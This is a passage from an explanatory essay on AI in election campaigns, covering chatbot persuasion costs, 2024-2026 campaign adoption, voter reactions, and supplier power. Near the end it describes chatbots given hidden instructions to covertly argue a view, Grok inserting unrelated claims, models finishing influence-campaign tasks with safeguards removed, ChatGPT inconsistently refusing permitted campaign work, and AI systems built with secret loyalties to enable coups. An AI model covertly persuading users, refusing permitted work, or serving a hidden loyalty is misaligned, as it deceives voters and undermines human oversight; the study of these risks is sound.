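where c is the cost of reaching one person, e is the effect measured in a survey, and s is the share of that effect that survives in real life. For e they used the 5 points that remained after five weeks, for both the video and the chatbot.

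Advertisements on Meta, the owner of Facebook, that invited people to talk with a chatbot produced 55 conversations for $199.74. Including five cents per conversation for the AI model, each conversation cost $3.68. The cost fell to $2.64 when people were offered $1 to talk. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, it was $2.39. A video advertisement on YouTube cost about five cents per viewer at 2024 election prices.

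To convert these prices into a cost per persuaded voter, Chen and colleagues assumed that all of a chatbot's effect carries over outside the survey (s = 1) and that 1% of an advertisement's effect does (s = 0.01). Under these assumptions, persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by advertisement.

The comparison depends almost entirely on the two values of s, the share of the survey effect that videos and chatbots each keep. The 1% used for video was the lowest guess among the 12 experts surveyed. Their median guess was 14%, at which persuading a voter through YouTube would cost about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14%, persuading a voter through the unpaid Meta advertisements would cost about $530. For those advertisements to beat YouTube, a chatbot must keep at least 74 times as large a share of its survey effect as a video does. Newer models are about 50% more persuasive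 on the tuition question, which lowers the required ratio to about 50.

Chatbots probably do keep a larger share, because someone who chooses to talk is paying attention, but the study did not measure how much larger. Results from presidential elections suggest 1% may not be too low for advertisements there. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that 22 extra advertisements per person shifted the margin by half a percentage point. At five cents each, that is $1.10 per person, or about $220 for each vote added to the margin. Chatbots were also much less persuasive in the American presidential race, so their cost per vote would rise there too.

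### A small and a large campaign

The prices above make it possible to compare campaigns of different sizes. Suppose one candidate is running for a state legislature in a district with 40,000 adults, and another is running for governor in a state with 8 million. Both show every adult the Meta advertisement that offered $1. In the test, 102 of the 8,253 people who saw it (1.2%) wrote at least one message to the chatbot.

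| | State legislature | Governor |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who see the advertisement | 40,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Conversations | 494 | 98,900 |
| Cost of getting people to talk | $1,280 | $256,000 |
| Cost of the AI model | $25 | $4,900 |
| Voters persuaded if the full survey effect holds | 25 | 4,900 |
| Cost per persuaded voter | $53 | $53 |
| Voters persuaded if 14% of the effect holds | 3 | 690 |
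| Cost per persuaded voter | $377 | $377 |

Both campaigns pay the same amount per voter, and the smaller one can afford the whole effort, at about $1,300. But even under the favorable assumption, each candidate persuades only 0.06% of adults, because almost nobody accepts the invitation. Once everyone has seen the advertisement, a richer candidate cannot buy more conversations at this price. The real response could be even lower, since the invitation came from a university, and people tend to respond less to other sponsors. A chatbot that openly works for a candidate may also persuade less. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports such an effect for ChatGPT.

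Getting people to talk accounts for 98% of the cost in the table. If AI models became free, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by only $1 under the favorable assumption.

Skilled argument has nevertheless become much cheaper. At the £30 an hour that the elite debaters earned, a 14-minute conversation costs £7 in wages, while Chen and colleagues paid five cents for the AI's part in a conversation in their study. An outsider with no volunteers gains more from this than a party or union that already has thousands. The outsider also doesn't need a voter database to be persuasive, because personalization adds so little.

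A campaign that wanted an AI specially trained to persuade would have to collect its own training conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body involved in the British experiments, does not release its transcripts, partly because others could use them to train such systems, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. At the Prolific price, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000, around half of what the candidate for governor spends in the table and a hundred times what the candidate for the legislature spends. A national party could pay once and share the trained system among all its candidates, as it can with message tests.

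Supporting resources matter most in finding people who will talk with AI about politics. Many voters already use chatbots but seldom discuss politics with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion during everyday use had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. A candidate with a large following or email list can send invitations for almost nothing and avoid most of the cost in the table. Famous incumbents, large out-parties and a few outsiders have such audiences. The people on those lists are mostly supporters, so AI would be more useful for getting them to donate, volunteer and vote than for changing their minds.

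## Who used AI in election campaigns from 2024 to 2026

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Many people expected deepfakes, realistic recordings or images faked with AI, to deceive voters on a large scale. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared them to an atomic bomb, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

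In the best-known American case, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls in January 2024 in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The recording reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). The consultant behind the calls had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, whose campaign denied knowing about them. Biden won easily, even though voters had to write in his name.

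*Don't Panic Yet*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, concluded that AI influenced the 2024 elections much less than people had predicted. Fakes were already easy to make without AI, since a real photograph with a false caption often works as well as a deepfake. Voters had far more political material than they could read or watch, and they judged a video more by who posted it than by how realistic it looked. *The AI Election Panic* adds that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, found no significant evidence that AI had changed any results.

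These findings are better at ruling out large effects than small ones. Nobody compared similar places with more and less exposure to AI content, as researchers did for radio and 3G, so a shift of half a percentage point could have gone unnoticed. One of the review's arguments is also out of date, because it relied partly on early tests in which chatbots were no more persuasive than the best existing messages. Newer models have since been more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The argument about attention still holds. If the source of a video matters more than its quality, cheap production is most useful to politicians who already have an audience.

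### Pakistan, Indonesia, India and Japan

Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison while his party campaigned for the February 2024 election. At an online rally in December 2023, the party used an AI copy of his voice to deliver a speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. The party had lost the right to use its symbol on the ballot, so its candidates ran as independents. The government also suspended mobile phone service on election day. Khan's candidates still won 93 seats, more than any party. Two rival parties formed the government, and Khan stayed in prison.

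AI let Khan address voters after the authorities had silenced him, which he could not have done with money alone. But he was already one of the country's most popular politicians, and many voters were angry about his imprisonment, so it is impossible to tell from the election result what effect the speeches had.

In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto's campaign for the February 2024 presidential election used AI to create a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him, which it spread on social media and posters. Prabowo was the defense minister and a former general whom critics accused of human rights abuses, and he had lost two previous presidential elections. He won about 58% of the vote. The cartoon may have softened his image, but his running mate, the son of the popular outgoing president, Joko Widodo, probably helped him more.

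Both governing and opposition parties used AI in India's 2024 general election. The BJP, which governed nationally, used it to translate Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches into regional languages. The DMK, which governed the state of Tamil Nadu but was in opposition nationally, released AI videos of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who had died in 2018. The BJP fell from 303 seats to 240 and lost its majority, while the DMK's alliance won every seat in Tamil Nadu.

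In these three countries, AI reproduced the voice or face of someone voters already knew. In Japan, the candidate who used it was an outsider. Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024 without a party. An AI avatar of him answered about 8,600 questions from voters on a YouTube livestream. He finished fifth of 56 candidates, with 2.3% of the vote. In 2025 he founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house of parliament. In February 2026 the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, in an election that the governing party won by a landslide.

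Anno is the clearest example of an outsider who built a campaign around AI and later won office. Other candidates may find his success hard to copy. He worked in technology and campaigned mainly on it, so his avatar demonstrated his message and drew news coverage. Japan also fills some seats by proportional representation, which lets a new party win them with a small share of the vote.

### Adoption in the 2026 midterms

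By 2026, American campaign staff were using AI much as other office workers do. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 and found that 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier (*Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting*, 2026). They used it mostly for internal tasks such as drafting documents and summarizing research. In a smaller survey of 68 campaign professionals, 74% said that AI would be essential to compete within one or two election cycles (Campaigns & Elections, *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*).

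Large consulting firms had better tools than small ones. The table uses the AAPC's figures. Agents here are AI tools that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own.

| Employees at the firm | Pays for enterprise or custom AI | Pays for individual subscriptions | Uses only free versions | Has used AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 14% | 76% | 18% | 33% |
| 6 to 25 | 33% | 60% | 4% | 37% |
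| 26 or more | 61% | 42% | 2% | 49% |

The gap may grow, since 72% of consultants at the largest firms expected to use AI significantly more than in 2024, compared with 44% at the smallest. But a firm's size is only a rough guide to the size of its clients, and the survey leaves out candidates who cannot afford a consultant. Some of them may use a chatbot for work they would once have had to pay a firm to do.

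Republicans, who held the White House and both houses of Congress, adopted AI faster than Democrats. In the AAPC survey, 64% of Republican consultants used it daily, against 49% of Democratic ones. The survey covered only about 96 consultants from each party, so the gap is barely larger than chance would plausibly produce, but it was about the same in 2025. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee made more than half a dozen AI advertisements against Democrats. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini.

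This does not fit Karpf's argument that the party out of power has more reason to innovate. Attitudes to the technology may have mattered more than which party had lost the last election. In the AAPC survey, 43% of Democratic consultants expected AI to be bad for campaigns, compared with 21% of Republican consultants.

Republicans also used tools that simulate voters. One company, Aaru, builds AI agents that together resemble an area's electorate and then polls them. Republicans who had used it told Axios it was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. If it is also accurate, it could help candidates like Randy Bryce, who spent heavily on polls. So far, the evidence for its accuracy is mostly praise from its users.

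Some campaigns let AI talk to voters directly. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that text with voters in the style of a candidate. By October, campaigns were experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Texting favors candidates who already have good contact lists.

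### What the spending records leave out

Campaign finance records give little information about who used AI. The Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). That is a small fraction of the candidates for the 470 seats up for election. Consultants told the Post that the true number was higher. A candidate may use a free version or hire a firm that has its own subscription, and few want to publicize their use of AI.

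The Republican National Committee, OpenAI's largest political customer, reported spending only about $9,700. The campaign of Melissa Chaudhry, a Democrat in Washington State, reported spending $220.70 on ChatGPT, according to The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs*. A campaign can therefore start using a chatbot for almost nothing, so a lack of money does not explain why it would go without one.

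No published count divides AI use in the midterms between incumbents and challengers, or between rich and poor campaigns, but there are examples of both incumbents and challengers using it. In Texas, Senator John Cornyn attacked his primary challenger, Ken Paxton, with an AI music video that parodied the song "Love Shack" (Caldwell, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*). In Georgia, the challenger Mike Collins released a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram, which Ossoff had never said.

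Incumbents also use AI in their official work. Members of Congress and their staff use it to write speeches and news releases and to sort letters from constituents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reports that Democrats spent the most on AI in the House, even though their party's campaigns were slower to adopt it. This resembles the congressional recording studios of the 1950s and 1960s, except that challengers today can buy the same chatbot for a small monthly fee. The member's remaining advantage is the constituent mail, which records what thousands of voters want and gives the office a reason to write back.

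Data from the midterms could also help future campaigns. Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) reported after the election that the data AI companies had gathered would help direct future advertisements to very specific audiences. Since personalizing arguments adds little to their persuasiveness, the data would mainly help campaigns choose whom to contact.

### Challengers in safe seats

In *AI and the Future of American Politics*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders predicted that AI would make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats. They argued that AI is a useful tool for such candidates and that using it can get an obscure race into the news.

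Their examples support the second reason better than the first. Jason Palmer, a little-known rival of Biden, campaigned with AI avatars and won the 2024 Democratic contest in American Samoa, but only by 51 votes to 40. Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Pennsylvania, was the first to use an AI caller that could hold a conversation, and lost her primary. Two challengers to Representative Don Beyer of Virginia debated an AI version of him after he declined to debate them. Beyer won with about 70% of the vote.

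A challenger could make news by using an AI avatar in 2023, but probably no longer could by 2026. Schneier and Sanders expected voters to be used to AI in politics by then, after years of deepfakes from the White House's account.

In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026), conservative activist Mark Meckler predicted that a wave of poorly funded candidates would win because AI could replace expensive consultants, who he said generally charge 15% for placing advertisements. Whether that helps the poorer side depends on which costs AI removes. If a challenger with $400,000 and an incumbent with $2.7 million, close to the House averages for 2020, each spent half their money on advertising, removing the fee would save the challenger $30,000 and the incumbent about $200,000. Both would save 7.5% of their budgets, but the incumbent's advantage in dollars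 would grow.

Savings on fixed costs, by contrast, are a larger share of a small campaign's budget. If AI replaces a $20,000 video, the challenger saves 5% of the budget and the incumbent less than 1%. Schneier and Sanders are therefore probably right that AI adds proportionally more to what a small campaign can do, but they are less likely to be right if "difference" means votes. A safe seat may have a margin of 20 points or more, and the chatbot campaigns in the earlier example persuaded only 0.06% of adults, even under favorable assumptions.

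Primaries are more promising, because primary voters seem easier to persuade and the primary is often the only competitive election in a safe seat. Angie Nixon's low-budget victory in the Florida Senate primary is the kind of result Meckler had in mind, but her large online following is a more obvious explanation than AI.

Nobody has tested either prediction against the 2026 results. A proper test would compare challengers who used AI with similar challengers who did not, but the spending records are not enough to identify reliably who used it.

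### The Democrats' victory

The Democrats' victory in the midterms is no evidence that AI helps the party out of power. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since 1946 except 1998 and 2002, so the Democrats would probably have gained seats without AI. Their consultants also used it less than Republican consultants did, but the victory doesn't show that AI loses elections either. Both parties used AI nationwide, and one election result cannot show what would have happened without it.

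AI was also an issue in the campaign, which is easy to confuse with its use as a tool. A candidate could win votes by attacking AI companies and still use a chatbot to write speeches. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape important races. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, planned to spend $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans who had voted to block state regulation of AI, according to *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026). AI companies and their leaders were also large donors, contributing over $180 million before the election, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026).

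### What voters think of AI outreach

Campaigns have a reason to hide their use of AI, because voters dislike it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured this dislike in an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk with them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot, and whether its purpose was to inform or persuade. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

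| Outcome | AI instead of a person, US | AI instead of a person, Britain | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Wish to avoid the campaign in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
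| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

Using AI hurt the organization's reputation at least as much as openly trying to persuade people did. In the United States, the effect on reputation was about 0.4 standard deviations, which is substantial for a short description. The two penalties did not reinforce each other, and in Britain they partly overlapped, although the researchers had expected persuasion by AI to provoke an especially strong reaction.

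People were just as willing to talk with the chatbot as with a person. Willingness was fairly low for both, averaging 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain. This suggests that the main risk of AI outreach is resentment among people who hear about it, rather than a lower response rate. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted somewhat better to the chatbot than others did, perhaps because they didn't have to argue with a stranger.

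Nobody in the experiment talked with a chatbot, and the campaign always opposed the participant's view. Supporters who get a text from their own candidate's bot may mind less. The experiment also did not compare incumbents with challengers. An unknown candidate might suffer more, because the chatbot could be the first thing a voter learns about the campaign, but this is untested.

### Suppliers' rules and disclosure laws

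OpenAI prohibits candidates from using its tools to generate advertisements, but two of the 39 candidates wrote in their filings that they had used their subscriptions for advertising. In the summer of 2026, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers, and it wrote several. Some weeks later, it refused the same request. It also wrote a fundraising email for a specific candidate but declined to do so again later that day.

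A rule that works only some of the time mainly burdens campaigns that obey it or have no alternative. A large campaign can hire a firm with custom tools or pay someone to run an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off. A first-time candidate with one subscription has to accept the chatbot's refusal or keep rewording the request. Eric Wilson, a Republican consultant, complained to the Post that a campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its early-childhood education policy but not to write a social media post promoting it.

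A week after the midterms, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* that Google had clarified that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures, even if they disclose it. Office-holders are usually better known than their challengers, so such a rule may protect them more often, but it also stops a rich incumbent from running ads that use AI to fake a challenger's statements.

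More than 30 states limit the use of deepfakes in campaigns, according to the Post. Many have little money to enforce these laws, and opponents have challenged some as unconstitutional. In the AAPC survey, 68% of consultants were at least somewhat familiar with state disclosure laws or proposals, but most had not changed how they worked. Campaigns disclose their use of AI less than voters would like, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and politics.

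Nobody has measured whether these laws burden small campaigns more than large ones. A national committee has to follow dozens of laws but has lawyers to help, while a candidate for a state legislature faces only one state's law but may have to interpret it alone. Candidates who obey disclosure laws may also lose support that rivals who ignore them would keep, because voters distrust messages they know came from AI.

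Well-connected candidates can avoid some of the blame for AI advertisements. Consultants told the Post that they expected campaigns to leave more of these advertisements to super PACs, outside groups that can spend unlimited amounts, as campaigns already do with negative advertisements. The super PAC's name then appears on the advertisement instead of the candidate's. A challenger without such allies has to take the blame or do without the advertisement.

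Penalties can also come too late to affect the election. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden calls $6 million eight months after the New Hampshire primary. In 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

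## AI companies and governments as persuaders, and the concentration of power

Even if every campaign had the same chatbot and every rule applied equally, the company that supplied the chatbot could favor one side. The company builds a widely used model and sets its instructions and limits, so it decides what the model will argue for. Television station owners also decided what to broadcast, but anyone could watch a station and complain about it. A chatbot answers each voter privately, which makes favoritism harder to see.

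### How suppliers could gain power

Hackenburg and colleagues, in the study that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, describe two ways persuasive AI could strengthen those who are already powerful. First, governments, large companies and rich campaigns can most easily get the best systems and use them to replace their professional persuaders. Second, an AI supplier can affect an election result without campaigning itself, by letting its model argue for one candidate and not the other. This can happen even if both sides have equal access to the model.

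AI companies already decide what their models will do in politics, mostly to prevent abuse. Anthropic tested whether its models would carry out tasks for an influence campaign. With safeguards on, its latest models refused nearly every task. With safeguards removed, two models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half of the tasks, though they would still have needed a lot of human direction. A company can therefore use its own models for tasks that the public version refuses.

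An AI company could tilt a contest without refusing to serve any candidate, by quietly limiting the speed and length of one candidate's chatbot's replies. The limits that erased AI's lead over the coached debaters cut its effect on opinions by 4.2 points, or about 30%. A campaign whose chatbot was limited this way might blame the instructions it had given the chatbot.

Competition limits this kind of leverage, because a campaign can switch to another supplier or run an open-weight model. In a test by Velez and colleagues with 1,000 people, the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 had about two-thirds of the effect of Claude Sonnet 5. A campaign that lost access to the best commercial models would therefore keep much of its persuasive power. But a campaign cannot choose which chatbot voters have on their phones. A supplier that wants to persuade its own users does not have to find people to talk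 to, which accounts for most of a campaign's costs.

Persuasive AI could also spread power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Because it persuades by giving people a lot of information, it could also leave citizens better informed. Both benefits depend on what AI replaces. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so even a chatbot that makes mistakes could improve on it.

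In the experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants could hardly tell the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied. If voters cannot detect false claims, the accuracy of what they learn depends mainly on the companies that train the models and the people who deploy them.

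### Grok in May 2025

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. Musk had made similar claims. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them.

A single edit changed what Grok told people across X, and no outside editor or broadcaster could refuse to carry it. Users noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. The episode is good evidence of how much control a supplier has, but it doesn't show that the claims persuaded anyone. A company trying to change opinions would probably make subtler edits.

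### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested the subtle version. They built a chatbot service with many of the features of ChatGPT and Claude, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

For the next eight weeks, the covert group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups' chatbot had no such instruction. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

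The hidden instruction was for the model to wait for a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and then add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose this subject because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about work and money. AI companies are also interested in it, so a supplier might want to promote it.

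| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on basic income | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

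The open conversation changed opinions about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument. The covert argument's effect on opinions was barely distinguishable from zero, and it had no detectable effect on the hypothetical vote.

One reason is that 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, although the study paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's version of the service. They estimate that reaching as many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

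Lack of exposure explains only part of the result. The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on those people was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

or a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably too brief to persuade many people.

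The covert group rated their chatbot as more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it less during the eight weeks, but the study was paying them to stay, so the results cannot show how many customers a company would lose.

### What a more determined supplier could change

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive users away. Their conclusion is convincing for a company that changes one instruction about one subject. But the instruction they tested was deliberately restrained, and a company could do more. It could train a model to be persuasive, as the British experiments did with considerable success, or have it draw on slanted sources. It could also favor the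 left or the right across many subjects, which would give it more opportunities to persuade.

Each of these steps would leave more evidence. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so auditors can send the chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes. They have more chances to detect a slant that covers many subjects.

A supplier could also wait for users to raise the subject. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed either to present social media positively or to be balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that a hidden instruction works much better when the conversation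 is already about the topic it concerns.

Other features of the study could have made its estimate too low. Participants knew that they might see persuasive information, and had used the service for only a month before the persuasion began. People may trust a chatbot more after using it for years. The estimate could also be too high, because opinions about basic income should be easier to change than a vote for president, and few real users have a reason to hold ten conversations a week.

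Even a small effect could decide a close election. If 30% of voters used one company's chatbot and it moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift by 0.6 percentage points. That is slightly more than the effect of the 22 extra presidential advertisements in Spenkuch and Toniatti's study. A campaign has to pay for every advertisement, while the company would only have to edit the chatbot's instructions. But 1% is a generous assumption, because it comes from an estimate that could be zero and that concerns a subject on which people are easier to persuade.

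### How often voters ask chatbots about elections

In ordinary use, chatbots have few chances to influence votes. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations with Claude during one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. That is 25 conversations, and EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) notes that the 0.01% figure is the upper end of the margin of error.

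Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations and ranks it next to home furnishing. The half-percent figure apparently uses a narrower definition of politics than the 5.75% figure. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that more than 5% of American conversations on election day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put the figure at just over 1% in the weeks before the 2024 election, although that count also included use by businesses. Because the effects of persuasion fade, a supplier would gain most from influencing people on the day they vote.

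Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote when the contest was a judicial race or a ballot measure. Campaign contact also seems to work best when voters have no party label to follow, so these may be the elections in which a supplier has the most influence.

A chatbot's advice to individual voters can favor an incumbent even if nobody intended it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than City Council member Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and both women reached the general election. A chatbot that gives the same tactical advice to everyone with that worry is in effect endorsing a candidate. If the safest choice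 against a feared opponent is usually the best-known candidate, such advice will tend to help incumbents.

These figures cover only Claude, and people may use other chatbots differently. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. To reduce such errors, Anthropic and OpenAI added information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that gathers it from election officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes this change for ChatGPT. The added information helps with deadlines and polling places, but the companies still control how their models discuss the candidates.

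### The AI industry's campaign spending

AI companies and their leaders also tried to influence the 2026 elections openly, contributing more than $180 million. According to news headlines collected by Parallax, an anonymous website, there was a $100 million pledge for the midterms, and a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz targeted Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill. The industry's advertisements were about everything except AI, according to another headline.

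The industry was divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wanted more regulation. The group's advertisements in northern New Jersey warned residents that Congress could leave them vulnerable to harm from AI.

The industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored AI safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). It judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the industry may have lost partly because it backed the wrong candidates in a bad year for Republicans. Large outside spending also has diminishing returns, just as candidates' own spending does. The money could still have had effects that don't show up in election results, such as leading some legislators to drop a bill to avoid becoming a target.

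Campaign spending gives AI companies a conflict of interest. Urfi (2026) pointed out in *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude* that Anthropic was supporting candidates it favored while its chatbot was supposed to inform voters impartially. Donations often appear in public records, but unless outsiders test the chatbot's answers for slight bias, voters have to trust the company to keep its political interests out of them.

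### Governments and cheap persuasion

Governments can build persuasive AI, buy it or put pressure on its suppliers. Since 2023 China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values." In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality." Later that year Anthropic advertised its neutrality while the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*).

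A neutrality rule could protect challengers from a biased supplier. It could also help the governing party if officials treat their own views as neutral and their critics' views as biased. The outcome depends on who writes the test for neutrality. Anthropic's 94% came from its own evaluation, so it is weak evidence of what a government would accept.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, used a mathematical model to work out what rulers would do with cheap persuasion. The rulers prefer one of two policies, and their preference can change from one period to the next. They need the support of at least half the public to enact a policy, and can pay to change people's minds. Kunievsky's simulations use the cost

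cost = k × x²

where x is the share of the public that changes its mind. Cheaper persuasion means a lower k.

Suppose that a policy is worth 1 to the rulers, that k is 25, and that 70% of the public supports the policy the rulers want today. Suppose also that there is an even chance they will want the opposite policy next time. To switch, they would have to move 20% of the public, at a cost of 25 × 0.2² = 1, the policy's full value. If they reduce support to 60% now, they pay 0.25 today, and a later switch costs 0.25 instead of 1. The expected saving is half of 0.75, or 0.375. After subtracting the 0.25 paid today, the rulers have an expected gain of 0.125 from weakening a majority that currently agrees with them.

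In this model, whenever a single ruling elite changes public opinion, it moves opinion toward an even split, because the majority is easy to shift either way when the public is divided. The elite does this faster when persuasion is cheaper. Polarization here means only that the public is evenly divided, not that the two halves dislike each other.

Rivals who take turns in government have a reason to do the opposite. If the public is evenly divided, the next government can easily reverse the current one's policy. The current government may therefore prefer to build a majority so large that overturning it would not be worthwhile for its rival. In the two-period version of the model, a rival that values its policy at 1 will move at most √(1/k) of the public. The table applies this formula.

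| k | Largest shift worth paying for | Majority that a rival would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 60% |
| 25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 10 | 32 points | 82% |
| 4 | 50 points | 100% |
| 1 | 100 points | None |

As persuasion becomes cheaper, a government at first needs a larger majority to protect its policy, which can make the public more united. Eventually no majority is large enough to protect the policy, and both sides do better with a divided public, because they can more easily change the majority opinion when they are in power. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, the public also ends up evenly split when persuasion is cheap.

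The model is of little use for predicting who stays in power, because its rivals alternate on a fixed schedule and neither can lose an election or cancel one. In the model, the opposition also cannot persuade anyone until it governs, which is far from true in countries with a free internet. The model is more useful for understanding what a secure government might want from AI. Its assumption that AI makes public opinion easy to change fits the results of open conversations in paid surveys much better than those of the covert experiment.

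### Taking power without persuading the public

Rulers don't need to be popular if enough people still obey them. They have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and workers to pay taxes, all of whom can refuse. In August 1991, a coup by hard-line Soviet officials collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A head of government could insist on AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, attack computer networks or design weapons.

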